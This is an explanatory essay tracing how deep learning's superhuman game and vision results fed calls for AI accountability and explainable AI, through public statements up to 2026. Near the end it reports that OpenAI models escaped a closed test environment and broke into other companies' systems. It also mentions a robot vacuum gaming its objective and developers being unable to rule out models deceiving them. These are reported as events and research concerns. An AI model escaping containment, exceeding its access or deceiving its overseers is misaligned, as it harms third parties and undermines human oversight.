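# Concern about AI accountability after deep learning's superhuman results, and the call for explainable systems

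## What deep learning achieved from 2012 to 2018 and why accountability came into question

Deep learning builds computer programs by adjusting the numerical settings of a large network until it fits a set of examples, whereas in older programming people wrote the rules by hand. Between 2012 and 2018, programs built this way reached or passed human scores in recognising photographs, in many video games, and in Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). During this period, scientists, company heads and politicians began to ask publicly who would be accountable for machines whose decisions nobody could explain. Governments and research funders began to ask for systems that give people usable reasons for their outputs. The name for this field, explainable AI or XAI, spread with a US defence programme announced in 2016.

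The order of events fits the common account that deep learning's victories caused alarm, and that the alarm caused the demand for explanation. Whether the causes ran that way is harder to establish. The answer depends partly on which people the programs beat and on whether the systems that harmed anyone used deep learning.

### How a deep network learns

A network consists of simple units arranged in layers. *Playing for More than the Win* (Epstein, 2022) describes each unit as multiplying the numbers it receives by weights, adding the products, applying a simple curved function to the sum, and passing the output on. In an image classifier, the first layer receives the pixels and the last produces a score for every possible label. The weights start as small random numbers, so the first answers are worthless. During training, the computer runs a photograph, such as one of a leopard, through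 the network and measures how far the scores are from the correct label. It uses calculus to find which way to change each weight to reduce that error, nudges all the weights that way, and repeats the process with the next photograph. This procedure is called gradient descent, and after enough cycles the network labels photographs it has never processed before.

Nobody chooses the final weights. AlexNet, the network with which Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the main image-recognition contest of 2012, had about 60 million of them. Anyone with a copy can inspect every one and redo the arithmetic for a given photograph. What inspection does not supply is a reason. A single weight plays some part in recognising leopards and some part in recognising teapots, and the features that the middle layers compute need not match anything that has a name. An engineer who had to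 say why one image came out as "leopard" could truthfully print 60 million numbers. (Researchers have since devised many methods for extracting something more readable, with mixed success.)

Older programs were also hard to understand. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scored positions with a weighted sum of 8,000 terms, and Epstein notes that it might have been coded to list them all. Few people would accept such a list as an explanation, though each term had a meaning in chess and a grandmaster could have disputed it. The draughts program Chinook used a proof covering the whole game, but could report only that a better move existed. Deep learning made the problem much worse by removing terms that people could name.

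### The results and their human baselines

"Superhuman" in this literature means scoring better than a stated human baseline on a defined task, and that baseline is often more limited than the word suggests.

AlexNet won the 2012 ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, a contest that began in 2010 and gave every team the same set of about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses per test image, and its "top-5 error" was the share of images for which none of the five matched the label. The winning error in 2010 was 28.2%. In 2012 AlexNet's error was 16.4%, and the next team's was 26.2% (Russakovsky et al., 2014, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*). In 2014 all the leading teams used the same kind of network, and the winner, Google's GoogLeNet, had an error of 6.7%.

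The human error rate of roughly 5% comes from the same paper and is essentially the result of one man, Andrej Karpathy, who described the test in *What I learned from competing against a ConvNet on ImageNet*. He practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 from the test set, with all 1,000 categories and 13 sample pictures of each on the screen. His error was 5.1%, against 6.8% for GoogLeNet on the same images. A second annotator, who had practised on only 100 images, got 12.0% wrong. In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported the first published result below Karpathy's 5.1%, but added that this did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. According to *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), the contest's winning error fell to 3.57% later that year and to 2.25% in 2017.

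That caution was justified. Over a third of Karpathy's errors came from confusing similar animals, in a collection with more than 120 kinds of dog, and about a quarter from forgetting that a category existed. GoogLeNet had trouble with small or thin objects, such as an ant on a stem, which caused Karpathy no errors. The labels are also less reliable than researchers assumed at the time. Russakovsky and colleagues judged about 0.3% of their 1,500 test images to be wrongly labelled. *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026) applied much stricter definitions to ImageNet's separate validation set and found that about 12% of the labels were incorrect and a third of the images deserved more than one. The two counts cover different images, but when person and machine are only a percentage point or two apart, some of the gap may reflect agreement with faulty labels.

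In February 2015 DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought the year before, published a program called the deep Q-network, or DQN, which learned to play 49 Atari console games from the screen pixels, the score and the available actions. *From Pixels to Actions* (Kumaran and Hassabis, 2015) reported that DQN reached more than 75% of a professional games tester's level in over half of the games, on a scale where random play counts as 0% and the tester's score as 100%. The best human players score much higher than the tester. *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde, 2019) put the human world records for 58 games on the same scale and found a median of about 4,400%. Rainbow, a successor to DQN, had a median near 200% on that scale, which looked superhuman. Measured against the records instead, its median was 4.2%, and it beat the record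 in two games. The usual test stops a program after 30 minutes, while record holders play for hours, but when Toromanoff and colleagues lifted the limit, under stricter test conditions, Rainbow's median was still only 2.8%.

In Go, the human baseline was one of the world's best players. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned first from the games of human experts and then from hundreds of thousands of games against itself. It beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015. Between 9 and 15 March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, by four games to one. More than 200 million people watched, and the result drew attention far outside computing. Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, later traced his alarm about AI to hearing of a Go program.

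AlphaZero, which DeepMind announced in December 2017, dispensed with human games altogether. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, set out the method. A network with weights θ takes in a board position and puts out a list of move probabilities **p** and a forecast *v* of the result. A search looks ahead along the promising lines and returns improved probabilities **π**. The program plays both sides of a game this way until it ends with a result *z* (+1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), and training then adjusts the weights to reduce

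$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top} \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the game's result, the second penalises move probabilities that differ from those found by the search, and the third keeps the weights small. None of the terms rewards a move for having a reason a person could follow.

In 100 games against Stockfish, then among the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 and drew 72. In a longer match of 1,000 games, which Scientific American reported on in 2018, it won 155 and lost 6. The evidence that AlphaZero was "superhuman" is indirect, since it beat another program, and chess programs had been ahead of the best humans for years.

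### Move 37

The standard example of a successful decision that experts could not at first explain is AlphaGo's move 37, counting both players' moves, in its second game against Lee Sedol on 10 March 2016. In Google Arts & Culture's *The story of AlphaGo*, Fan Hui says that "no experienced human player would ever have played it". One commentator checked his screens for an error. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026) recalls that professionals thought the move was a mistake until, about a hundred moves later, the stone turned out to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Demis Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and has every reason to tell the story well, but the professionals' surprise is not in dispute.

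After the match, Google published DeepMind's estimate that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing the move. This figure measures how unusual the move was but doesn't explain why it was good. Lee's winning move in the fourth game, move 78, was given the same probability.

AlphaGo answered Lee's move 78 with a blunder. Early in the fifth game it played what looked like another, which Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*, described at the time as possibly a mistake and possibly "a creative and effective new move". Within a week, AlphaGo had played a brilliant move that looked like an error, an actual error, and a move that nobody could classify, and spectators could not tell them apart when they were played. Its running estimate of its chances of winning was of limited help. The Future of Life Institute reported that Hassabis said after the second game that the estimate was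 not always correct, and that his team had not been confident even when it was favourable.

Human experts can't always explain their decisions either. Hassabis has pointed out that top Go players often say a move "felt right". But people can question Lee Sedol, and other players share his vocabulary and training and recognise the kinds of mistakes he makes. These differences matter little in Go, because the final score shows who played better.

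### What a superhuman score leaves out

A system that scores high on one task may not do well on others. AlphaZero's method worked for three games, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each, and a network trained for chess cannot play Go well, as *Learning to Play* (2026) notes.

The best-known case concerns GoogLeNet, the ImageNet winner of 2014, which correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues then altered the pixels by amounts too small for a person to see, and the same network labelled the picture a gibbon. They found the alteration by holding the network's weights fixed and adjusting the image to increase the error, whereas training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Weld and Bansal (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, use the panda to argue that a system may make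 fewer errors than people overall and still make some that no person would make. They expect legal trouble to center on such errors, for instance when a self-driving car causes an accident that a human driver would have avoided.

Game programs can have serious weaknesses even after playing millions of games against strong opponents. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, published in 2022 by Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, demonstrated this with KataGo, a free program that uses methods descended from AlphaGo's and plays well above the level of human professionals. The team trained a second program solely to beat it. This program won by letting KataGo build a large ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounding the ring from outside. KataGo kept rating its position as favourable until it was almost too late to save the ring. The attacking program otherwise played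 poorly, and ordinary amateurs could beat it. People could also learn the strategy. In early 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a member of the team, won 14 out of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play. Games between sensible opponents would not have exposed the flaw, however many were played, because such opponents do not play that way.

This weakens the common argument that an opaque system's decisions need no explanation if its record is good enough. A record covers only the kinds of case that went into it. Anyone accountable for the system's decisions also needs some idea of which cases it doesn't cover.

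### Accountability and the terms near it

Accountability is a duty to answer to someone for a decision, with consequences if the answer is inadequate. Lechterman (2021), in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance*, breaks it down into who owes the account, to whom, for what, and by what standard. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, adds that a body with the right to judge must be able to demand information, discuss it, and impose a penalty, and that there is no accountability without the penalty. Kun's model is Magna Carta, under which four of twenty-five elected barons could bring a grievance to the king, and all twenty-five could enforce redress by arms.

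When a bank uses software to refuse a loan, the bank must account for the refusal to the applicant or a regulator under lending and discrimination law. If its account is inadequate, it may have to pay a fine or reconsider. The duty falls on the people and organisations that build or use AI, not on the software. Some philosophers call AI systems themselves accountable because they can be modified or deleted, but deleting the bank's program would not explain the refusal to the applicant. Finding who is responsible can be hard even when the software is simple, because many people and organisations contribute data, components and decisions.

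Transparency means that outsiders can see how a system works, for example by reading its code. It differs from accountability and is not enough to ensure it. Lechterman reports that when Reddit released the code that moderated its content, prominent computer scientists could not agree on how to interpret it.

A model is interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow directly, as a short list of rules is. Weld and Bansal describe an interpretable model for predicting death from pneumonia that had learned that a history of asthma lowered the risk, probably because asthma patients received fast and aggressive treatment. The model did well on past data but could have been dangerous for an untreated asthmatic. Doctors could see the mistake because they could read the model. When nobody can read a model, the alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after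 the decision. This explanation may not match what the model actually computed, and how closely it does is called its faithfulness. A right to explanation is a legal entitlement to learn the reasons for an automated decision about oneself, but it does not yet specify which kind of explanation is sufficient.

Liability is a legal duty to compensate for a harm, usually with money. It differs from a duty to explain, since an insurer can pay for a crash that nobody ever explains, and an official may have to justify a decision that harmed no one. Weld and Bansal argue that settling who is liable for an AI system's error requires understanding its decision. That is often true in practice, though a law could make the owner pay regardless of the cause.

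### Opacity from complexity and opacity from secrecy

A black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can see but whose reasons they cannot. A system can be a black box because it is too complex to interpret or because its owner keeps it secret. Publishing everything about AlexNet would not reveal its reasons, because its 60 million weights have no individual meanings. Publication could reveal a great deal about many scoring systems, the programs that rate people for such things as the risk of reoffending. These are often ordinary statistical formulas that a competent outsider could follow, but companies claim them as trade secrets. Lechterman's example is a tool that US judges used in sentencing. They did not understand its criteria, at least partly because the method was proprietary. Both causes can apply to one product, such as a bank's confidential neural network.

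Epstein writes that calls to hold AI accountable are partly a response to the opacity of the systems, and she has learned networks in mind. This is plausible, but she offers it as an observation in a paper about games. If the people demanding explanations were mostly thinking of secret formulas, AlphaGo had little to do with their demands, and a duty to disclose would address much of their complaint. If they were thinking of deep networks, disclosure would achieve little, and addressing the complaint would require either new technical methods or a ban on such models for some decisions.

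### Capability in 2026

The results of 2012–2018 now look modest. In his 2026 retrospective, Hassabis describes achievements ranging from DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, which predicted the structures of some 200 million proteins, to a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. He also describes AlphaProof, a direct descendant of AlphaGo that learned to write mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. AlphaProof and a second program, AlphaGeometry 2, had together reached silver-medal standard at an earlier Olympiad.

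People can accept a proof from AlphaProof without knowing how the system found it, because a checker tests each step against a standard that long predates the system. Go allows a looser check, since the final score shows whether the play succeeded without any explanation from the player. Nearly all the results that made deep learning famous could be checked without an explanation, which is a large part of why the systems' opacity did so little harm.

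A lender cannot wait to see whether refusing a loan was correct, because an applicant who never receives the money can neither repay it nor default. People also disagree about what makes a refusal fair, and the applicant can contest one only by learning what it was based on.

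## Public statements by scientists, executives and statesmen

Between May 2014 and January 2015, Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and many AI researchers spoke publicly about machines that might escape human control. These statements, the best-known warnings about AI from the period, mostly concerned machines that nobody had built and hardly mentioned loan applicants. Most of them don't mention deep learning's victories, and hardly any include a request for an explanation. They are therefore weaker evidence than one would expect that those victories alarmed serious observers, although people often cite them for that claim.

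### Warnings that came before the superhuman results

The earliest statement was *Stephen Hawking*, a May 2014 article in The Independent by four scientists: Hawking, a physicist at Cambridge; Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook; and Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). It was prompted by *Transcendence*, a Johnny Depp film about superintelligence that was then in cinemas. As signs of progress, the four scientists list self-driving cars, the computer that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the phone assistants Siri, Google Now and Cortana. They don't mention AlexNet, which was then two years old, and the *Jeopardy!* winner, IBM's Watson, did not use deep learning. They call these achievements "merely symptoms of an IT arms race" and expect later ones to be far greater.

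They fear losing control of AI, and they take their argument from the mathematician Irving Good, who made it in 1965. A machine better than people at designing machines could improve its own design, the improved version could do so again, and the process might escape its makers' control. They write that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it, and its long-term impact on whether anyone can. The argument does not depend on what neural networks could do in 2014. They do imagine an AI developing weapons that people "cannot even understand", but they treat this as another sign of the machine's power, and they do not say that anyone should have to explain what an AI does. They want more research on the risks, and they name four non-profit institutes already doing it, including Tegmark's own Future of Life Institute.

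Musk, the head of SpaceX and Tesla, seems to have become alarmed about AI through *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In August 2014 he recommended the book and wrote on Twitter that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. On 24 October, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014), he told an audience at MIT that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat and that "we are summoning the demon", but he cited no result. He said he was increasingly inclined to favour "some regulatory oversight", perhaps national and international. Of the warnings made in 2014, this came closest to accountability, since a regulator can demand answers from a company, but Musk did not say what the regulator should demand. He had also invested in Vicarious, a company trying to build a program that thinks like a person, and had explained that he wanted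 to keep an eye on the field.

Hawking gave his most famous warning on the subject, that full AI "could spell the end of the human race", in a December 2014 interview. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he was answering a question about the new version of the system he used to speak, which learned his habits and suggested his next word. He called such primitive AI very useful, but he feared AI that could match or surpass people and redesign itself faster than biological evolution could respond.

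In a Reddit session on 28 January 2015, a user asked Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, how much of an existential threat machine superintelligence would be. Quartz's *Bill Gates joins Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking in saying artificial intelligence* reported that he was "in the camp that is concerned", but expected machines to do many jobs first and to become a worry a few decades after that. In the same session, he forecast that computers would be very good at vision, speech and translation within ten years (Design News, 2015). Deep learning was especially good at these tasks, so he expected it to succeed at them well before there was much to fear. A week earlier, he had said in an interview quoted in Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015) that he was not trying to "stop things or slow things down".

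All four statements predate the main results described as "superhuman". The first published ImageNet score below Karpathy's 5.1% and the full Atari paper both came out in February 2015, and AlphaGo did not play Lee Sedol until March 2016. DeepMind had circulated an early version of its Atari program in December 2013, but none of the four statements mentions it. A general impression that AI was speeding up may well have prompted the statements, and Hawking and his co-authors begin from it, but this is a weaker claim than the usual one that superhuman results prompted them.

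### The open letter of January 2015

In the first days of 2015, the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico, and on 11 January it released an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The letter lists image classification, deep learning's best subject, as one of six areas of "remarkable successes", alongside others such as legged locomotion. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, two of AlexNet's three creators, signed it, as did all three founders of DeepMind. Some of the people responsible for deep learning's superhuman results had therefore endorsed a call for caution before those results appeared.

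The letter's signatories make only a mild recommendation, for research to ensure that AI systems "do what we want them to do". The accompanying agenda, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), is more substantial, and parts of it concern accountability. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the manufacturers might receive 20,000 lawsuits instead of 20,000 thank-you notes, and they ask what legal framework would let society keep the benefit. They also ask how armed forces could fit autonomous weapons into the chain of command so that particular people remain responsible and liable.

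Russell and colleagues divide their technical programme into four parts. Verification means proving that a system has certain formal properties, and validity means making sure that a system with those properties doesn't still behave badly. Security covers deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control is the ability to correct a system once it is running. They write a verification result in the form "if the environment satisfies φ, then behaviour satisfies ψ", where φ stands for the designer's assumptions about the world and ψ for the requirements. A system with such a proof can still fail its users, because the world may not satisfy φ or ψ may be the wrong requirement. An example of a wrong requirement is telling a robot vacuum cleaner to collect as much dirt as possible, since it can empty its container onto the floor and collect the same dirt again. Proofs are harder for learning systems,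 because their designers don't know the environment or the final behaviour in advance.

Written requirements (ψ) would be useful to anyone holding a company to account, since they give an outsider a standard to judge by. But the agenda frames its problems from the builder's side, with questions such as "Did I build the system right?", "Did I build the right system?" and, for control, "can I fix it?" A defendant or a loan applicant would ask why the decision went against them, and no item on the agenda concerns systems that give reasons for their outputs. The agenda states that its examples are not exhaustive, but in early 2015 a broad group of experts could still write a detailed programme for making AI safe and beneficial without including explanation.

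### Kissinger and the machine that learned Go

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, came to the subject through the game of Go. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, which The Atlantic published in June 2018, he recalls that three years earlier he was about to skip a session on AI at a conference on transatlantic affairs, but stayed after hearing the beginning of the talk. The speaker described a program that would soon challenge the world's Go champions, and insisted that nobody could have programmed its ability in advance and that the machine had trained itself by practice. AlphaGo's famous victories came in the months after the talk.

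Henry Kissinger was disturbed by how a Go-playing program learned, which he heard about before it had beaten a champion. He wondered what would become of history once machines acquired knowledge "by processes particular to themselves" and applied it to ends for which people might have no category. He thought of the Incas, faced with a Spanish culture they could not comprehend. Aware that he lacked technical competence, he arranged informal discussions with people from technology and the humanities, and these made him more worried.

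There is no reason to doubt that a talk about Go alarmed him, but his memory of what he learned from it in 2015 may not be exact. He describes a program that received the rules of Go and then taught itself, which fits AlphaZero better than the AlphaGo of 2015, which had first studied the games of human experts. AlphaZero existed by the time he wrote the essay, and he uses it near the end to suggest how fast AI might advance. He may have confused the earlier program with the later one.

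The essay's main distinction is between automation, which finds means to objectives that people prescribe, and AI, which "establishes its own objectives". The game programs do not support this distinction, because DeepMind decided that AlphaZero should win, and its training formula rewards nothing else. Later in the essay, Kissinger himself writes that AI "knows only one purpose: to win". AlphaZero found ways to win without help, but those are means to the objective DeepMind gave it. This objection does not apply to a more modest version of his argument, that people may set a goal and then be unable to judge the methods a machine uses to reach it.

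That is close to the last of his three special concerns. The first is that AI may misread its instructions because it lacks context, and his example is Tay, a chatbot meant to be friendly that became racist and inflammatory. The second is that AI will change how people think, since Go players used to look to the game for lessons about the rest of life, while a program is trained only to win. The third is that AI may reach the goals people give it but "be unable to explain the rationale for its conclusions".

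Kissinger concedes that AI may already surpass people in pattern recognition, data analysis and games. He asks whether, if this advantage spreads to practical decisions and AI optimises situations in ways people would not have chosen, it will be able to explain in terms they understand why its choices are better. He argues that civilisations have always had ways of explaining the world, through religion in the Middle Ages, reason in the Enlightenment, history in the 19th century and ideology in the 20th. A society that lived by conclusions it could not explain would lose this ability, and the essay's title, "How the Enlightenment Ends", refers to that loss.

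Kissinger's one concrete example is a driverless car that must choose between killing a grandparent and killing a child. He suggests that the car, if asked for its reasons, could truthfully answer either that it did not know, because it followed mathematical principles and not human ones, or that people might not understand, because it had been trained to act and not to explain. Kissinger does not distinguish between the two answers, but they call for different remedies. If the training is at fault, engineers can try to build systems that explain themselves, as the US defence programme had proposed two years earlier. If the car has no human reasons to report, any explanation would be post-hoc, and somebody would have to test whether it matched how the car made its decision.

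Shortly after the passage on explanation, he asks who is responsible for AI's actions and how liability for its mistakes should be determined, but he does not answer. He proposes that AI developers ask themselves his questions and build the answers into their engineering, and that the US government consider a presidential commission of eminent thinkers. Neither step would require a bank, a court or a car maker to explain a decision to the person it affects.

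The essay is still the clearest case among the famous statements where a superhuman program led someone to worry about explanation and then to ask about responsibility. It came too late to have started the demand for explainable AI, which already had government backing in 2016.

| Statement | AI results cited | Main fear | Accountability or explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawking, Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek, May 2014 | Self-driving cars, *Jeopardy!*, phone assistants | Self-improving machines beyond control | Neither |
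| Musk, October 2014 | None | A threat to human survival | Regulatory oversight, without details |
| Hawking, December 2014 | His own word-prediction software | Machines superseding people | Neither |
| Gates, January 2015 | None in his answer on the threat | Superintelligence, decades away | Neither |
| Open letter, with the agenda by Russell and colleagues, January 2015 | Image classification, speech recognition and four other fields | Systems that do not do what people want | Liability and human responsibility, but no explanation |
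| Kissinger, June 2018 | The Go program, AlphaZero, Tay | People no longer able to explain their world | Both, as open questions |

### Replies from AI researchers

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply in February 2015. He said in Splinter's *The case against killer robots* that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. It might be a pressing problem centuries from now, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. He argued that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms, because translation programs had "read" nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He worried more about jobs. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham,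 2016) reported that he repeated the Mars comparison in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the date AlphaGo's match against Lee opened in Seoul.

Ng ended the 2015 interview by predicting that people would see more and more of what look like sparks of brilliance once machines had so much computing power behind them that people "no longer understand how they came up with a novel move". People reacted this way to move 37 a year later. For Ng, opacity helped explain why a machine seems clever, and he did not treat it as a problem to solve.

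Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle, objected to the warnings on other grounds. He had an institutional stake because Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen had set up the institute in 2014 partly to counter alarming messages about AI, according to Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us*. In December 2014, in remarks quoted in the University of Washington's *It's Time to Intelligently Discuss Artificial Intelligence* (2014), he argued that Musk and Hawking had confused intelligence with autonomy. He compared expecting AI to pursue its own purposes to expecting a calculator to start making its own calculations. He added that AI programs could not yet pass a science test for ten-year-olds, though they now can.

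After AlphaGo's match in Seoul, Etzioni told an audience in 2016 that the program "can't explain itself" and "doesn't even know it won"; GeekWire reported that he called it a fancy calculator. In an October 2017 lecture, he imagined meeting AlphaGo at a cocktail party and finding that it could not play poker, cross a street or tell him anything about Go. Kissinger soon treated AI's inability to explain itself as one of its gravest problems. The two men differed because they were addressing different questions. Etzioni was asking whether AlphaGo might turn on people, which seems unlikely for a machine too limited to discuss its own game. Kissinger was concerned about people relying on such machines to make decisions, and a machine that can't explain its decisions is a problem for the people who rely on them.

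Etzioni also polled leading AI researchers in 2016 on when superintelligence would arrive, and inferred from their mostly distant dates that they saw no threat. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Stuart Russell replied that November in MIT Technology Review with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would arrive but not whether it was a threat, and that Russell himself had chosen a date more than 25 years away. They argued that the danger came from deploying "an optimization process more intelligent than the humans who specified its objectives", and did not depend on a machine acquiring a will. This answers the calculator argument fairly well, because a program can do damage while pursuing exactly the goal it was given. Their reply also applies to Ng, whose case rested on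 how far off the problem was. Etzioni answered that both sides agreed that data were needed and that the media had distorted Bostrom's book, and apologised for having quoted an anonymous colleague who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump.

In October 2016, days after the White House issued a report on AI, Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo argued in *Nature* that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the systems already used in hospitals, courtrooms, banks and personnel departments. They quoted the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who said the trouble with computers is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world". Crawford and Calo had helped to organise the workshops behind the White House report, and came away convinced that there were no agreed methods for assessing the effects of such systems on people over time.

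Crawford and Calo take their examples from ordinary administration. Police in Chicago used computer-generated "heat maps" to identify the people most likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that this made those people more likely to become targets of police attention and did not reduce crime. Crawford and Calo also trace the pneumonia model's error about asthma to a hospital rule, so only someone who knew the rule could identify the cause. The rule sent asthma patients automatically to intensive care, and they therefore rarely appeared in the records as needing further care.

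Crawford and Calo's comparison between rich and poor is their most relevant one to the history of the demand for explanation. Wealthy investors can insist on understanding the financial decisions made for them, and this expectation had limited how far advisers could use machine learning. People with low incomes who apply for loans "are often left to wonder" why the lender turned them down. The difference lies in bargaining power and has little to do with the technology. Crawford and Calo want researchers to ask whether and when people affected by a system can question how it works, which is closer to accountability as defined here than anything in the warnings of 2014 and 2015. Their argument does not involve AlphaGo.

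They are less convincing when they claim that worry about the distant future distracted people from present problems. They assert that hypothetical situations had "dominated the public debate" but offer no measurement. Russell and colleagues also worried about the distant future, but they put their short-term priorities first and included liability, privacy and unemployment. Yet their agenda contains nothing about software that rates defendants or borrowers, so there was a gap even if fear of superintelligence did not create it.

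### From explanation to pace, 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a public appeal for work on explaining how AI models operate. He writes that outsiders are right to be alarmed that AI developers do not understand how their own systems work, and he traces a range of dangers to this opacity. Developers cannot rule out that a model will deceive them, he argues, because they cannot see what leads it to act as it does. Nor can they block every trick for extracting dangerous knowledge, because they discover the tricks only by trying them. He adds that the law requires mortgage decisions to be explainable, which keeps opaque models out of mortgage assessment.

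Amodei wants the kind of explanation that Anthropic's researchers seek in "features", combinations of a network's units that correspond to a recognisable concept, and "circuits", the steps by which one feature activates another. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which together with "capital" leads to Austin. Amodei reports that more than 30 million features have been found in one medium-sized model, and guesses that even a small model may contain a billion concepts. He hopes for something like a medical scan that would show a model's faults before release, and has set Anthropic the goal of having interpretability "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

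Anthropic's Dario Amodei asks more researchers to work on interpretability and asks governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, though he thinks it is too early for a law requiring interpretability scans of models. He also asks for export controls on chips to China, which might give the United States a lead of a year or two. It could use some of that time to let interpretability catch up. The scans would help engineers and perhaps regulators, but they would do little directly for someone refused a loan. Disclosure would let outsiders compare companies, but he proposes no penalty for those with poor practices, so disclosure alone would not make them accountable. Amodei acknowledges a commercial interest, since Anthropic hopes to gain an advantage in industries that pay a premium for explained decisions.

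In a footnote, he doubted that any slowdown was possible, even among companies in democratic countries, and compared attempting one to stopping a freight train with a toe. He thought it might become "just barely possible" with compelling evidence of danger, which did not yet exist. Fifteen months later, he signed a letter asking for the means to slow down.

Two disclosures came shortly before it. In June 2026 Anthropic revealed that Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's code, and called for a globally coordinated mechanism for a pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment and broken into other companies' systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The models were working on a test that people had set them,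 so Etzioni's distinction between intelligence and a will of one's own still holds, though it is less reassuring than he found it.

The letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on 28 July. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, reproduces it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Its signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, see a real risk that progress will accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask only that the US government support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that the signatories "don't want a pause" but want the option of one, with a third party to support it.

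The signatories present understanding as something people are about to lose, and time as the remedy. More time may also lead to better explanations, but the signatories mention only addressing emerging risks, developing security measures and strengthening oversight. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks AI may well destroy humanity, complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's security breaches or human extinction. Mowshowitz agrees that the phrase is ambiguous but defends it because people with different fears could then sign the same text. In September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws took up the call in a letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) and pressed the companies themselves to cooperate on pacing.

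Hawking and his co-authors raised many of the same concerns in 2014, including machines that improve machines and doubt about whether anyone can stay in control. By 2026 the people expressing that doubt included hundreds who had built the systems, and they could cite actual events. Neither letter includes a request that people judged by a machine be given reasons.

### What a signature or a speech can establish

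Public statements are good evidence of what a person was willing to say on a given date, and sometimes of why. Only Kissinger could report that a talk about Go had unsettled him. There is little evidence besides his essay that a game program had this effect on any statesman, and the essay is evidence about only one.

More than 70 AI and safety researchers had signed the 2015 letter at its release, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), and the total later passed 11,000. The signatories included both Musk and Etzioni, who had publicly rejected Musk's fears a month earlier. Tegmark had circulated the letter in the hope of finding common ground between people who shared those fears and people who did not, so the list of signatories does not show who was afraid.

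Signature counts also need careful reading. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that "Pacing the Frontier" had 1,134 signatories on its first day. A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) saved that evening in *Pacing the Frontier* shows 267 of them as anonymous. Mowshowitz cites one estimate, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, that 9.8% of employees at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google DeepMind had signed. Those who didn't sign may have disagreed, feared for their jobs or never opened the link.

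The effects of such statements are harder still to establish, with an occasional exception. On 15 January 2015, four days after the first open letter was released, Musk gave $10 million for research grants to carry out the letter's recommendations, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. The gift was plainly connected to the letter. But Musk had been calling AI an existential threat since the previous year, so the gift does not show that the letter persuaded anyone who was not already worried.

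## How newspapers and researchers wrote about superhuman AI

Newspapers write about AI every year, so their archives give a steadier record of concern than public statements by famous people do. Some researchers have counted how often particular worries appear in those archives. Others have studied how journalists and scientists describe AI, and asked whether the descriptions help its makers escape responsibility.

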